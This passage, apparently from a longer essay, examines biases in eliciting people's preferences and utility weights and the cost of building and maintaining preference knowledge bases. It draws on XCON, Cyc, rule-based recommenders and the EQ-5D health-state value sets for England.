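The Cavalier still wins by a small margin with as much adjustment as Fischer found for swing weights. Monat designed the example to give a wrong result, and he accepts that insufficient adjustment does no harm in many decisions. It is risky when the options are nearly equal on an attribute the person considers very important.

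Monat's own remedy is to leave the importance weights alone and score each attribute on the range the person already has in mind, say from $12,000 to $20,000 for a car. An early report by Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, gives this some support. Its two experiments suggested that people think of a plausible range when they judge importance, and see no reason to change their weights when an odd option is added or removed. But von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on such an intuitive range were no better than weights based on other ranges, so the remedy needs more evidence than Monat offers. Fischer's figures suggest that asking for explicit trade-offs is the better choice.

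### Weights that grow when an attribute is split

The analyst decides how finely to divide what the person cares about. Time can be one attribute, or it can be split into duration and delay. In a utility model, the constants for duration and delay should together count for as much as the single constant for time did. *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, 1988) reports an experiment in which people weighted three objectives, described using three, four, five or six attributes. The objectives described in more detail received significantly more weight. This happened with several weighting techniques, though somewhat less with those that derive weights from judgements of whole options. Weber and colleagues suggest that people give more weight to things that are spelled out for them because those things come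 to mind more easily.

*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* offers another explanation, in which people start by dividing the weight equally and then adjust it too little. Suppose the traveller's true weights are 0.6 for price, 0.2 for time and 0.2 for comfort, and she moves only halfway from an equal division. With three attributes she starts each at 0.33, so she gives price 0.47 and time 0.27. If the analyst splits time into duration and delay, each with a true weight of 0.1, she starts each of the four attributes at 0.25. Duration and delay then get 0.175 each, which raises the total for time to 0.35, and price falls to 0.43, although her preferences have not changed. An analyst who knew how far people usually adjust could work backwards to the true weights, which is roughly the correction that the paper proposes.

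The designer of a preference knowledge base chooses its attributes, and the way they are divided can bias the weights people give. Wellman's model of the aneurysm patient had separate attributes for the discomfort of the carotid operation and the discomfort of the bypass. If a hospital asked patients to weight all the attributes in the model, they would probably give surgical discomfort more total weight than if it were a single attribute, and every patient's answers would be biased in the same direction.

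### How much can people handle?

Listing more attributes also makes the questions harder. In 1978, Paul Green and V. Srinivasan reviewed conjoint analysis, a market research method in which people rank or rate descriptions of complete products and the researcher infers what each feature is worth to them. They advised using at most five or six features when each description includes all of them. With more features, people have too much to take in and tend to simplify, for example by ignoring some features. The car-rental problem has 26 attributes, far more than this limit, which is one reason local questions about a few attributes are attractive.

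*Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation* (Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues, 2012) reports three studies of whether people will put up with elicitation questions. In the first, 32 people, mostly students and researchers in information technology, stated their preferences about holidays in eight ways. A holiday had a location (Mediterranean, Alps or Scandinavia), an accommodation (apartment, hotel or camping) and a type (relaxation, city trip or active), which makes 27 combinations. Some tasks dealt with complete holidays and others with one feature at a time. The participants ordered cards, gave ratings on a nine-point scale, or used a cartoon face that changes expression as the mouse moves and records pleasure, arousal and dominance. After each task they rated, from 1 to 7, how much effort it took and how much they liked it.

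Ordering all 27 holidays took the most effort and was the least popular task. Rating single features took little effort, with a mean score of 1.9, compared with 2.8 for rating complete holidays. But tasks that took more effort were not always less popular. Rating holidays with the cartoon face scored 3.9 for effort, and people liked it about as much as the ordinary scale.

Only one of the eight methods could reveal signs that people's preferences for one feature depended on the others. The participants started from a random holiday and changed one feature at a time until they reached their favourite, then did the same to find their least favourite. If someone ranks locations in the same order whatever the accommodation and type, and likewise for the other features, their favourite holiday has the best value of every feature and their least favourite has the worst, so the two should have no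 values in common. For 34% of the participants, they shared at least one. Pommeranz and colleagues conclude that a model with independent features does not suit everyone, which agrees with the evidence from prenatal testing. Some of the overlap could come from people who were indifferent between two values or stopped looking too early. The task required a few easy choices, but the participants found it more effortful and less intuitive than putting the values of each feature in order.

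The next study, run online, measured how much detail people volunteer. Its 41 participants, aged 11 to 58, judged 30 songs and 30 pictures of famous people. They had to give a thumbs up, thumbs down or neutral rating, and could then add, in order, stars, the cartoon face and their own words. In most cases they stopped at the thumbs. They went further when they liked or disliked an item, reaching an average level of 1.98 out of 4, compared with 1.60 for neutral items. They also gave more detail about familiar items and things they owned. People seem willing to elaborate on opinions they already have, which is a problem when an analyst's model needs numbers for outcomes they have never thought about.

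In the last study, eight people tried four prototypes of a program that elicits preferences about jobs. The prototypes let them chat with a virtual agent (secretly a researcher), arrange notes on a screen, correct a ready-made profile such as "family-oriented", or adjust the importance of their interests and watch the scores of job offers change. They answered on behalf of an imaginary 35-year-old father who wanted a new job. Afterwards, two groups designed their own interfaces, and both put interests, detailed preferences and job offers side by side. The participants liked having a profile as a starting point, but most had trouble choosing one that fitted.

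These are small studies, and the last is only exploratory. They mostly measured what people liked, which may not produce an accurate model. Pommeranz and colleagues cite an experiment by Aloysius and colleagues in which people were less willing to accept a decision aid that forced them to make explicit trade-offs. They found it took more effort, felt more conflict and considered the system less accurate. But Fischer's results favour trade-off questions, which gave the weights that responded best to the range. An analyst may therefore have to choose between questions people like and questions they answer well.

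### Is there a preference to measure?

So far, the errors could be faults in the instrument, like a thermometer that reads too high. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published an experiment that is harder to dismiss in this way. One of their pairs of bets was:

- the P-bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- the $-bet: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

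The two bets have almost the same expected value, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people choose the P-bet when asked which they would rather play, but many of the same people put a higher price on the $-bet when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students did this for every pair in which they had chosen the P-bet.

No utility function can describe such a person. Suppose she prices the $-bet at $6 and the P-bet at $4. The $-bet is then as good to her as $6 and the P-bet only as good as $4, so any utility function that fits her prices must rank the $-bet higher. But she chose the P-bet. If she acted on all three judgements, a dealer could sell her the $-bet for $6, let her swap it for the P-bet and buy that back for $4, leaving her $2 poorer with neither bet.

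A common explanation is that people attend to different things in the two tasks. Choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. When setting a price, which is an amount of money, people start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough. Random mistakes would produce reversals in both directions, but these go mostly one way. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that the effect would disappear under proper experimental conditions with real money at stake, but it persisted.

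Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff concluded more generally from results like these that people often have no ready answer and construct one while the analyst is questioning them. With Lichtenstein, they argued in 1980 that people are most likely to know what they want when a matter is simple, familiar and something they have experienced. On an unfamiliar matter, the wording, the order of the questions and the examples can all shape the answer. Fischhoff later described two positions that an analyst has to choose between. If people hold articulated values on most subjects, the analyst only has to ask clearly. If they hold only a few basic values, such as wanting to be healthy or to treat others fairly, they need help and time to work out what those values imply for each new question. The aneurysm patient would have to do this when asked what probability of a stroke he would accept for an extra year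 of life.

In other experiments, people have constructed their preferences as they decided. Pommeranz and colleagues describe work by Simon and colleagues in which participants, while still deciding, came to place more value on the attributes of the option they eventually chose and less on those of the options they rejected. They also cite a study by Fischer and others, which found that people give the most important attribute more weight when they choose between options than when they adjust one option until it matches another. This is a concern for the standard gamble, in which the analyst uses matching to predict a choice.

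These findings are compatible with people having some stable preferences. Nobody in these experiments preferred losing money to winning it, and a patient's preference for more years of healthy life does not depend on the order of the questions. The evidence mostly concerns judgements of how much worse one outcome is than another, which is the information a utility function adds to a ranking.

Sometimes the change is an improvement. In an example from qualitative decision theory, which studies decisions based on incomplete and non-numerical information, a man tells his financial planner that he wants to retire at 60. He is restless at work, uneasy about his health, and more timid about financial risk than he used to be. The planner works out several scenarios, and he dislikes them all. When asked, he can't give a compelling reason for choosing 60, and he has much stronger reasons for keeping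 his salary and benefits. The planner also tells him that a large proportion of early retirees are restless and dissatisfied. He decides to change nothing for at least five years and to try harder to enjoy his job.

The planner has not tricked or pressured him. If she had recorded "retire at 60" at the start and optimized for it, she would have served him badly, even though the record was accurate. His belief about what early retirement is like changed, and he also worked out that the age of 60 had never been important to him. An ordinary utility model can handle the change in belief by changing a probability, as long as its outcomes describe how contented he will be and not just the year he stops work. It cannot represent the discovery that a stated goal was arbitrary.

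### The decision analysts' reply

Decision analysts have long known about most of these problems, and the best of them never proposed to accept a person's first answers as final. In their textbook, Keeney and Raiffa advise the analyst to ask for the same information in several ways, show the person any contradictions, and let her revise her answers until she is satisfied with the whole set. They present utility theory as an aid to people who want to be consistent, not as a description of how people behave unaided. On this view, the laboratory results are a reason to use their method, since people wouldn't need an analyst if their unaided judgements already obeyed the theory.

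This is a strong reply, because many of the experiments collected quick answers from students about small sums and gave them no chance to reconsider. When the woman gives $15 a utility of 0.5 by one method and 0.69 by the other, an analyst can show her both answers and explain that they disagree on whether she prefers $15 to a 60% chance of $30. She might realize that she had been thinking of the $15 as money already in her pocket and decide that this shouldn't matter. An analyst can also ask for weights with time as one attribute, then ask again with time split into duration and delay. For the car buyer, it would be enough to ask whether saving $200 is worth having the worst car on everything else.

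John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade (1999) accept that people construct their preferences and ask how to construct them well. They propose a "building code" for the process, by analogy with the rules for building houses. A preference, like a house, can be built badly even if it did not exist beforehand. The analyst should make sure that the person has considered the relevant objectives and alternatives, understands the ranges involved, has faced the trade-offs, and has seen the problem framed in more than one way. The result is then judged by the quality of this process rather than by whether it matches some hidden true value.

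However, people can always remove a contradiction by changing either answer, and which one they change may depend on the analyst. Two careful analysts could lead the same patient to different utility functions, and consistency checks wouldn't detect this because each set of answers would pass. A better test would take the same people through the whole process twice, with different analysts, and compare the resulting advice. Agreement would be good evidence that something in the person had guided the construction of the utility function. Reconciling several versions of each answer also takes much longer than asking a single round of questions.

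Plott, who had failed to make the reversals go away, later proposed a more optimistic view, the discovered preference hypothesis. On this account, people do have consistent preferences but have to discover them by choosing, seeing what happens and choosing again. Their early answers are impulsive, and their answers become more reliable with practice. James Cox and Grether found some experimental support for this in 1996, when the usual pattern of reversals faded as people priced the bets in repeated auctions with feedback.

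But people need repetition and prompt results to learn from an auction, and they may partly be learning to follow the market price. A frequent flyer may well discover how much avoiding a missed connection is worth to her. A patient who faces the aneurysm operation once gets no practice, and a pregnant woman deciding about a test can't try out the possible results. So even if Plott is right, his account helps least with the decisions where people most want a careful model.

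### Error, bias and a change of mind

Suppose the traveller gives the direct flight a utility of 0.85 in March and 0.75 in June. Her attention may have slipped, the analyst may have asked the question differently, or she may now dislike airports less. The right response depends on which of these happened.

If the difference is random error, averaging several answers will help. For example, if single answers scatter around her real value with a standard deviation of 0.10, the average of four independent answers has a standard deviation of 0.10/√4 = 0.05. In practice the gain is smaller, because people remember what they said and repeat it. Algorithms that tolerate wrong answers can also compensate for some of this error.

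Averaging does not remove a systematic bias. The gap between 0.69 and 0.5 in Sprenger's model would remain after a thousand repetitions of each question, and a large sample of patients does not help either if every question has the same fault. The analyst has to change the question, ask it in forms whose biases pull in opposite directions, or correct the answer with an estimate of the bias. A correction is riskier for one person than for a group. Sprenger's λ of 3.4 is an estimate for a whole sample, so using it would overcorrect the answer of a person who is less sensitive to losses than that estimate.

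If a person's preference has really changed, however, the analyst should replace the old judgement. Averaging 0.85 and 0.75 would give a number that never described her preference, and correcting the new answer towards the old one would be worse. Ideally, the analyst should also record when she gave each judgement and what it depended on, so that they know to interview her again after a new job or diagnosis.

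Asking the same question twice cannot by itself distinguish random error, bias and a real change of mind. People may give the same biased answer both times, which makes the method look reliable, while someone who has changed her mind for good reasons makes it look unreliable. The analyst can learn more by repeating the question within one session, when a real change is unlikely, and then asking it in another form. The scatter between the repeats gives a rough measure of random error, and a consistent gap between the forms points to bias. If the answers in a later interview differ by more than these can explain, the analyst can ask the person what has changed.

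## What does a large base of preference knowledge cost to build and maintain?

Interviewing the traveller again after a new job or a diagnosis takes time, and somebody has to do it for every user of a preference knowledge base. The builders of expert systems had a similar problem early on. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, had helped to build Dendral, a program that inferred chemical structures from laboratory data. In 1977 he described acquiring knowledge as the critical bottleneck in artificial intelligence. He believed that the performance of programs like Dendral depended mainly on the knowledge stored in them, and getting that knowledge out of experts was slow.

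This problem is now known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Felfernig, Friedrich and colleagues use the term in *Constraint-Based Recommender Systems* for the work of knowledge engineers, who must turn experts' knowledge into a formal representation that a program can run. Because the engineers seldom know the field and the experts can seldom program, many entries take time from both. Preferences add another difficulty because each user is the only expert on her own judgements.

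### The parts of a preference knowledge base

Suppose a travel company wants a preference knowledge base for choosing flights. It needs:

- An attribute vocabulary. Somebody has to decide that class, connections, duration and delay are the things to ask about, give each one a set of levels, and write down what the levels mean. A missed connection, for example, could count as a delay or as a longer journey.
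- Independence conditions. The company has to establish that the value of a better seat depends on the duration of the flight but not on the delay.
- Rules and defaults. Travellers prefer the cheaper of two otherwise identical flights, but a traveller whose employer pays may not care.
- Each user's judgements. The GAI model of the flight takes 26 answers.
- Checks for contradiction. Two rules can conflict, a user's answers can conflict with each other, and an answer can conflict with a default.

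All the users can share everything on this list except the judgements. If the prenatal results hold more widely, they may not be able to share some of the independence conditions either.

### What Wellman could not automate

Wellman ended his thesis by describing the faults of the Utility Reasoning Package (URP), his store of utility theorems and the programs that apply them. He expected more engineering to fix some of them. He had designed the facility for questioning users and the knowledge base for health but had not built them, so he called some of URP's promised abilities an untested hypothesis. One of these was switching between psychological theories when interpreting a person's answers. A user could withdraw the assertion that pain and length of life were independent, but could not describe how one affected the value of the other. Wellman also called the program "user-hostile" because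 users had to know something about its internal design to work with it.

Wellman had no good ideas about the other faults. When URP failed to find a best option, it could not use the failure to work out what to ask next. It was also very complicated, because it relied on several large reasoning tools, including a computer algebra system, and every extension would add more components. Wellman thought some of this complexity was necessary to take utility theory seriously, since other decision-making programs represented preferences too simply.

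The most serious of these faults was that the user had to supply the attributes. Wellman conceded that any success might be due to somebody having "fed it the right formulation to begin with". Choosing attributes takes a great deal of knowledge about the world, which a general-purpose program does not contain. He hoped that a knowledge base for each field would supply some of it, but he had not worked out how a program would use it to select attributes. URP therefore automated the use of the theorems, which hardly ever change, but people still had to supply the changing vocabulary and judgements.

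Wellman also said that decision analysts rarely applied their methods even to their own problems, which he blamed on the effort involved. He knew of no real application that used anything more complex than a multiplicative utility function or several nested together, so in 1985 he had no large utility base to learn from. The best evidence on maintenance comes from hand-built systems that store other kinds of knowledge.

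### XCON

The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold its VAX computers as collections of parts. Customers often ordered incompatible parts or left out parts they needed, so technical editors checked each order by hand. In 1978 DEC and a group at Carnegie Mellon University led by John McDermott began building an expert system for this job, first called R1 and later XCON. The first prototype, from 1980, had about 750 rules and a database of some 4,000 parts.

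According to Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, DEC spent over 50 person-years turning the prototype into a product, and the number of rules rose to about 3,500. At 220 working days a year, that is roughly four days for each rule added, although the total also covers testing and other engineering. Bobrow and colleagues give a breakdown of some 2,500 added rules:

| Purpose of the added rules | Share |
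| --- | --- |
| Major refinements of the existing knowledge | just under 40% |
| Minor refinements to improve the output | 10% |
| New types of computer | about 35% |
| New tasks, such as laying out cables | about 15% |

About half of the growth therefore came from doing the original job properly. A travel company that starts with a few dozen sensible defaults should expect the same, because many of the exceptions appear only when real customers use the system.

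The rules also went out of date. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years, about half of which changed every year. That is about 14 rules every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and DEC was writing its successor in a new language designed for easier maintenance.

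AT&T also had high turnover in its product knowledge. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, describe PROSE, a similar system that AT&T used for telephone equipment. They cite a DEC estimate that 40 to 50% of XCON's product knowledge changed each year, and report that some AT&T products came close to that rate. The maintainers were troubled most by having no control over when the changes came. If engineers added a feature to a product, the system was of little use for ordering it until somebody updated the knowledge base.

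DEC also had to train people to do this work. Polit, in *R1 And Beyond*, recalls that the first maintenance group was mostly engineers with no expertise in artificial intelligence, and that none of them knew the language the rules were written in. They needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could take over. When DEC acquired a related system for its sales staff, the XCON group had no time to maintain it, so the company had to train more people. It eventually set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

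DEC got good value for the money it spent on XCON. The system configured over 97% of VAX-11 orders, faster and more accurately than before. Customers paid only once their machines were working, so fewer mistakes meant earlier payment. Bobrow and colleagues call the cost of maintenance high but very worthwhile.

### Cyc

XCON covered one company's products. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down the common sense that people use on every subject. According to *CYC*, Lenat's own account of the first decade, the project had taken 100 person-years of work and produced about 100,000 general concepts and a million handwritten axioms.

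*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023) describes how people identified each useful axiom individually, wrote it in a logical language and entered it into the knowledge base. For example, to work out whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling, a program needs something like a rule that parents are pleased when their children achieve things, which is close to a default about preferences. The team began with a simple format similar to today's knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things. Over several years they found that they needed a language almost as expressive as English, and by the late 1980s they had moved to one. The designer of a preference base may also find that the chosen format cannot express what users want to say.

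Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, puts Cyc's eventual total at about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. That is less than $7 and about seven minutes per assertion, compared with four days for a rule in XCON. The number of entries is evidently a poor guide to the effort required. A rule in XCON had to work with thousands of others and produce a computer that DEC could assemble, while an assertion in Cyc might state one simple fact.

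Liu considers the project a failure because the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting, a program that would learn for itself by reading, never came. Liu is judging the attempt to build general intelligence, and companies did find some uses for the knowledge base. But even after three decades of work on general knowledge, they couldn't use it as it stood. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), a representative of the company behind Cyc said that its staff interviewed experts and read the client's documents for each application.

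### How much of this applies to preferences

XCON and Cyc were not utility bases. XCON's rules were mostly about which parts fit together, and they changed because DEC kept changing its computers. In a preference model, much of that change would affect only the facts. If an airline moves a flight or its passengers miss more connections, the company updates the outcomes and their probabilities, and the traveller's utility function stays the same. A yearly turnover of 50% is therefore probably too high an estimate for preference knowledge, although the attribute vocabulary may have to grow when airlines begin to offer something new.

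Mistakes, however, are easier to find in a configurator than in a preference base. A computer with a missing part does not work, and somebody complains. A travel company that assumes everyone dislikes connections may recommend the wrong flight to a customer who enjoys a long stop in Lisbon, and she may buy it without noticing the mistake. DEC sorted problem reports into errors in the parts database, incorrect rules, missing rules, mistakes in the input and misunderstandings by the person reporting, and made somebody responsible for each of the first four. A company with a preference base could copy this system, but it would receive fewer useful reports.

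The need for trained staff and the need to keep adding exceptions should both carry over with little change. How hard it is to manage interactions between rules depends on how often the rules share attributes. A base of 6,200 rules has about 19 million pairs that could conflict, too many for anyone to check by reading.

### Recommenders that work from rules

Knowledge-based recommenders are the closest commercial equivalent of a preference knowledge base. They help people choose complicated products such as financial services, cars and cameras. Felfernig and colleagues describe the type that uses constraints, which are explicit restrictions on what can go together. One set applies to the customer's requirements, so that a customer can't, for instance, combine a high willingness to take risks with a short investment period. Another set, the filter conditions, links the requirements to product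 properties.

In an example from financial services, the catalogue has three products:

- savings, with a 3% expected return, low risk and a minimum period of one year
- bonds, with 5%, medium risk and five years
- equity, with 9%, high risk and ten years

One filter condition limits customers who want a short-term investment to products with a minimum period under three years. Another limits those with a low willingness to take risks to low-risk products. A beginner who wants a safe, short-term investment therefore gets the savings product, and the program can explain why by listing the conditions that excluded the others. She does not have to say how much extra return would make up for more risk.

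Rules like these can contradict each other even when each one looks reasonable. Felfernig and colleagues give a knowledge base of five rules, two of which are:

- A customer with a high willingness to take risks must invest for the long term.
- A customer who invests for the long term must expect a return of between 4% and 9%.

To test the rules, an expert enters a customer who is willing to take high risks and wants a return above 9%. The first rule requires her to invest for the long term, and the second limits her return to at most 9%, so the program finds no solution. It then searches for a minimal conflict, which is a set of rules that clash with the test case but stop clashing if any one of them is removed. Here the set consists of these two rules, and the expert has to decide which one is wrong because the program can't. This method also finds only the contradictions that a test case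 exposes, and experts have to write or approve the test cases.

Customers can also ask for things that no product offers. In another example from Felfernig and colleagues, a customer wants single shares, medium risk, a three-year investment and a return of at least 5%. None of the four products in the catalogue meets all her requirements:

| Product | Type | Risk | Minimum period | Return | Requirements not met |
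| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Stock fund | Medium | 4 years | 5% | Type, period |
| 2 | Single shares | High | 3 years | 5% | Risk |
| 3 | Stock fund | Medium | 2 years | 4% | Type, return |
| 4 | Single shares | High | 4 years | 5% | Risk, period |

If the program drops as few requirements as possible, it recommends the second product, which misses only one. But that product is riskier than she asked for. If she cares most about risk, the third may suit her better, although it misses two requirements. Felfernig and colleagues note that designers can assign a penalty to giving up each requirement. These penalties work much like scaling constants, and somebody has to get them from the customer or guess them. Designers also need utility theory when several products meet every requirement and the program has to rank them. The rules reduce the number of trade-off questions, but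 some customers still have to answer them.

Felfernig and colleagues describe CWAdvisor, a commercial tool for building such systems that companies have used for several dozen applications since 2002. Domain experts enter rules through a visual editor, and the tool runs the test cases before a new version goes into use. User studies found that this saved significant time. In financial services, engineers and experts had to build the first version together, but the experts could then make many of the changes themselves, such as updating product tables and adjusting constraints.

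Even so, adding a question for customers requires changes to the rules, the dialogue and the web pages, and the tool automates only part of this. Preferences also change. Customers may no longer be satisfied with a picture resolution they once considered good enough for an A4 print, and the company has to notice this before it can correct the rule. In 2025 more than 50 researchers met at a workshop of a large artificial intelligence conference to discuss building a shared knowledge resource. They favoured an open collection of knowledge modules that many applications could use, which would at least spare each company from writing the common parts again. Language models that draft rules may also reduce the work of adding entries, but somebody still has to check them.

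### What one new attribute costs

A hypothetical company has 1,000 users, each of whom takes one minute to answer a question. Airlines begin to offer internet access, and a flight can have none, messages only, or full access. The company wants to add internet access to its existing utility functions.

In an additive model, each user has to answer two more questions. One is where "messages only" falls on a scale from no access to full access. The other is how the whole range of internet access compares with the range of an attribute already in the model, which gives the new scaling constant. The program can then shrink the old constants in proportion so that all the constants add up to 1 again. The total is 1,000 × 2 = 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours.

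But internet access may matter more on a long flight, and less to somebody who plans to sleep in business class. If so, it belongs in the factor for duration and class, which has 5 × 3 = 15 cells. Three levels of internet access raise this to 45, so each user has to value 30 new combinations. Across all users, that takes 30,000 minutes, or 500 hours.

| Where internet access goes | New answers per user | All users, at one minute an answer | All users, at ten answers an hour |
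| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate term in an additive model | 2 | 33 hours | 200 hours |
| Duration and class factor | 30 | 500 hours | 3,000 hours |

The last column uses the pace of the women interviewed about prenatal tests, who had harder questions to answer.

The figure of 30 also depends on the 15 old answers still being valid. Those answers can fill the cells for no access if everyone was imagining a flight without internet. The company must also repeat the old questions for any users who had imagined being able to work online.

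The company needs half an hour from each user, who has already sat through one interview and gets only better advice about internet access in return. Many would probably not bother with a second interview, just as most people in the online study gave a song or picture a thumbs up or down and stopped there. The company could give those users an average value, or wait to ask a user until she faces a choice that depends on internet access. Both options save time, but until she answers, her utility function is incomplete or partly based on other people's preferences.

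### What the company gets for its money

Advocates of knowledge-based modelling can reply that the work is less burdensome than it looks, because much of it is done once for all users. Suppose the shared part of the flight knowledge base takes five person-years, or about 8,800 hours. That is almost nine hours per user with 1,000 users, and about five minutes with 100,000. The 26 personal answers still take each user 26 minutes. The shared and personal times are equal at about 20,000 users, and beyond that point most of the time goes into the users' own answers.

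Wright and colleagues report that account teams, engineers and customer service clerks used three different interfaces to a single knowledge base in AT&T's PROSE system, so its maintainers did not have to keep several copies consistent. AT&T also used the same platform for several products. The software checked for inconsistencies as engineers entered the rules and again during testing, which made maintenance easier. Getting the specifications for one of these products to the factory took seven to fourteen days before PROSE, which could produce a valid order at the push of a button. Savings like these can justify a lot of maintenance, but AT&T did not have to interview its customers about their utilities.

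Leaving preferences out of the knowledge base also causes problems, because the program then has a hidden objective, as MYCIN did. Wellman also cited ABET, a program that chose treatments for patients with disturbed blood chemistry. When two imbalances called for different treatments, it used a special mechanism to compare how urgent they were. This was a judgement about what mattered more to the patient's health, though Wellman doubted that the designer saw it that way. If such judgements are scattered through a program, a change to one rule can alter its priorities without anyone noticing, whereas maintainers can at least find and test preferences that are stated explicitly.

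Explanations also have some value to users. Felfernig and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants who used recommenders with features such as explanations, suggested repairs and product comparisons felt they knew more about the products and trusted the recommendations more. This measures what people felt, and they could also come to trust a bad recommendation. Good explanations also take extra work, because two knowledge bases can produce the same recommendations while only one provides reasons that a customer can follow. Results on sales are harder to interpret. Visitors to a travel site who used its interactive guide were more than twice as likely to make a booking request as those who didn't, but people already planning to book may have been more likely to use the guide.

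The expense of a preference knowledge base is easiest to justify for things people rarely buy. Someone who bought a house fifteen years ago has provided one data point, from a time when she may have had a different job and no children. Collaborative filtering predicts what a customer will like from the choices of similar customers. Felfernig and colleagues report a comparison, based on a cigar retailer's records, in which it was more accurate than a knowledge-based recommender once it had ten or more ratings from a customer. A regular smoker soon makes that many purchases, but a house buyer almost never does. An estate agent could pool the single purchases of thousands of buyers to learn what people in her position tend to choose, but would still have to ask her how much further she would commute for a garden.

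## What do national tables of health-state values show about the cost?

A national health service cannot interview every patient whose treatment it pays for, so many countries use a value set, a table that gives a utility for every state of health a standard questionnaire can describe. Researchers question a sample of the public and publish the averaged results, and health economists may then use the table for decades. Because value sets store utilities, their history is more direct evidence on cost than the history of XCON or Cyc.

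### Five answers and one number

The most widely used questionnaire of this kind is the EQ-5D, which asks about five attributes, called dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original 1990 version has three levels for each dimension and so describes 3⁵ = 243 states. A version released in 2009 has five levels (no problems, slight, moderate, severe, and extreme or unable) and describes 5⁵ = 3,125 states. Five digits identify a state, from 11111 for no problems to 55555 for the worst.

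A value set puts these states on a scale where full health is 1, being dead is 0, and states that people consider worse than being dead are negative. *Valuing health‐related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2017) gives a table for England in which state 23245 is worth 0.247. A patient in this state has slight problems with walking and usual activities, moderate problems with self-care, severe pain and extreme anxiety. If a treatment reduces her pain from severe to slight, her state becomes 23225, which is worth 0.460.

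Over ten years, this patient has 10 × 0.247 = 2.47 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) without the treatment and 4.60 with it, a gain of 2.13 before any discounting of later years. If the treatment costs £50,000 more than her existing care, the health service pays 50,000/2.13, or about £23,500, for each QALY gained. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which recommends treatments for public funding in England, began using a threshold range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY in April 2026. This treatment falls below that range, so it would count as good value.

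### Trading years of life

The values come mostly from a method called time trade-off. It resembles the standard gamble, except that the person pays for better health with years of life instead of risk. The interviewer describes two lives:

- In Life B, the respondent lives for ten years in the state and then dies.
- In Life A, she lives for a shorter time, t years, in full health and then dies.

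A computer program raises or lowers t until the respondent finds t healthy years about as good as ten years in the state. The value of the state is then t/10. If she settles on six healthy years, its value is 0.6.

Some respondents would rather die at once than spend ten years in a very bad state. For them, the interviewer adds ten years of full health to the start of both lives. Life B is now ten healthy years followed by ten years in the state, and Life A is still t healthy years. If a respondent finds the two lives equally good at t = 5, she would give up five healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones, and the value is (5 − 10)/10 = −0.5. The lowest possible value is −1, when a respondent would give up all ten healthy years to avoid the bad ones.

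The formula assumes that every healthy year is worth the same. Suppose a respondent judges five healthy years to be as good as ten years in the state, but cares less about distant years than about the next few. Five healthy years are then worth more than half as much to her as ten healthy years, so the state is worth more than the 0.5 the interviewer records.

### How 86 states become 3,125

Paul Dolan published the first UK value set in 1997, for the three-level questionnaire. In the early 1990s, about 3,000 people had valued some 40 of the 243 states in time trade-off interviews, and Dolan used regression to estimate the others. His model subtracted an amount for each problem and a further amount, known as the N3 term, if any dimension was at its worst level. The worst state had a value of −0.594, and 84 states were worse than being dead. Devlin and colleagues trace part of this to an older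 procedure for valuing states worse than dead, which could produce values as low as −39 that the researchers had to rescale.

The England study began in 2012. Ipsos MORI, a market research company, selected 2,220 addresses at random, sent each one a letter with six first-class stamps, and chose one adult from each household. The researchers gave 48 interviewers a full day of training, checked their results at least weekly, and gave more training to anyone who produced unusual data. Of those invited, 996 people (47.7%) completed the interview in their homes.

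Each person used time trade-off to value ten of 86 states: the worst state, one of the five states with a single slight problem, and eight of 80 others that covered the range between these. Each of the 80 states therefore received about 100 valuations. Nobody valued the other 3,039 states, which make up 97% of the table.

To fill in these states, Devlin and colleagues fitted a model that starts at 1 and subtracts a number for the level of each dimension. There are four levels below "no problems" on each of the five dimensions, so the model needs 4 × 5 = 20 numbers. The regression looks for the 20 deductions that best reproduce the answers as a whole. State 23245, for example, gets

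1 − (0.058 + 0.080 + 0.050 + 0.276 + 0.289) = 0.247

The respondents also said which state was better in each of seven pairs. Their answers show how much one problem matters relative to another, but not where being dead falls on the scale. The final model combined these choices with the time trade-off answers.

The model is additive, so reducing severe pain to slight pain adds 0.213 to every patient's health-state value, whatever their other problems. The prenatal interviews suggested that this is a strong assumption for any one person, but Devlin and colleagues found that adding interactions between the dimensions did not improve the model's fit to the sample.

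The data needed many adjustments before this worked. The researchers excluded 23 people who had given all ten states the same value and 61 who had valued the worst state no lower than the mildest. Of the 912 people left, 150 had given more than one state a value of 0. The researchers suspected that these people were unwilling to give negative values, and treated their zeros as "zero or less". They did the same for 27 people who had given the worst state a value of 0 but rated several better states below zero. Even then, some of the fitted models implied that a worse problem could raise the value of a state, so the final model did not allow this. In the final model, extreme anxiety or depression lowers a state's value by only 0.004 more than severe anxiety or depression does.

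### The dispute over the England values

The Department of Health and Social Care commissioned an independent review of the study. According to *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026), the reviewers were mainly concerned about how some time trade-off interviews were conducted and how logically inconsistent answers were treated. Four outside experts also questioned the reliability of the data and the modelling methods.

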